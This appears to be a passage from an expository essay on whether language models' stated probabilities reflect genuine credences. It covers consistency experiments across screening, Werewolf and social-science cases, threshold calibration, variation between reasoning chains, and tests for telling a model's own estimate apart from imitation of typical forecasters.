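Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one hidden number per case could account for many different outputs. They collected 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Three of the responses were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model should act whenever the probability is above one third if

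- the prompt sets a threshold of one third,
- missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or
- acting is a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

The researchers estimated the hidden number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, predictions from a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance accuracy of predictions from all the other responses. This is the strongest evidence so far that a stated probability can reflect something more general in the model's behaviour.

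A model that always wrote half its credence could still put cases in the right order, so Smolin and Wilder also estimated the stated probability at which each model started to act. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in the prompts, while weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent choices and often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. A weak model might write 60% for a rate cut and still refuse a bet that would be worth taking at anything above 33%. Risk aversion could explain some refusals, so they don't prove that the 60% misstates the model's credence.

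Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts its commitment better than it predicts whether the model is correct. A behaviourist expects a credence to predict what a model does, so stated confidence can meet that expectation even if it is a poor guide to the truth.

These experiments also leave unclear whether a stated probability reflects what the model believes in general or only what it concluded in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several reasoning chains about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. If one chain about the March meeting leads to 60% and another to 80%, each number may accurately report the belief reached in that conversation. The average of 70% describes the model's general tendency, but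 perhaps no single conversation would produce it.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs in the full sense, and they note that a sceptic could accept all their results. Keeling and Street would probably agree, because they think researchers are making claims about mental states, which consistent choices alone don't establish.

### The model's own estimate or a typical forecaster's?

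A model could state 70% because that is what a typical commentator would write. Bartsch and colleagues note that pretraining teaches a model to approximate text by many speakers, and that the model learns to express the inconsistent beliefs of many groups. Post-training changes which answers are likely, but if it rewards numbers that look reasonable to a human grader, a typical commentator's number will score very well. A proper scoring rule doesn't rule out imitation either, because a model can earn a good score by repeating the forecasts of well-informed commentators.

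Consistent choices don't rule out imitation, because a model that imitates one forecaster throughout could state that forecaster's probabilities and place that forecaster's bets. Asking the model whether the number is its own wouldn't help much either. Bartsch and colleagues had models continue a sequence of numbers and, separately, give the rule behind it. GPT-4's two answers were consistent 82% of the time, more often than those of the other models they compared, but it greatly underestimated its own consistency.

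Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different numbers, such as questions where the model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. GPT-3, for example, was strong on computer security and weak at multiplication. If a model like it states high confidence on security questions and low confidence on multiplication, it isn't simply copying how confident people are. This is easier to test with factual questions than with forecasts, because the test requires knowing where the model is more or less accurate than people.

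An evaluator could give the model information that other forecasters lack. Suppose commentators put the chance of an interest rate cut in March at 70%, and the prompt adds an unpublished inflation figure that should lower it to 40%. In separate conversations, the evaluator asks for the chance of a cut and for the number a typical commentator would give. A model that answers 70% to both is probably repeating the commentators, or has failed to understand the figure. If it answers 40% to the first question and 70% to the second, it can distinguish the chance of a cut from the commentators' estimate, and the evaluator can check which number predicts its advice to borrowers.

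An answer of 40% could still be an imitation, this time of a forecaster who has seen the figure. If the model's advice and bets also fit 40%, a behaviourist would have no reason to care whether the answer is an imitation. A mentalist would need evidence from inside the model. For example, an experiment might show that changing an internal state that represents the chance of a cut changes both the stated number and the advice.
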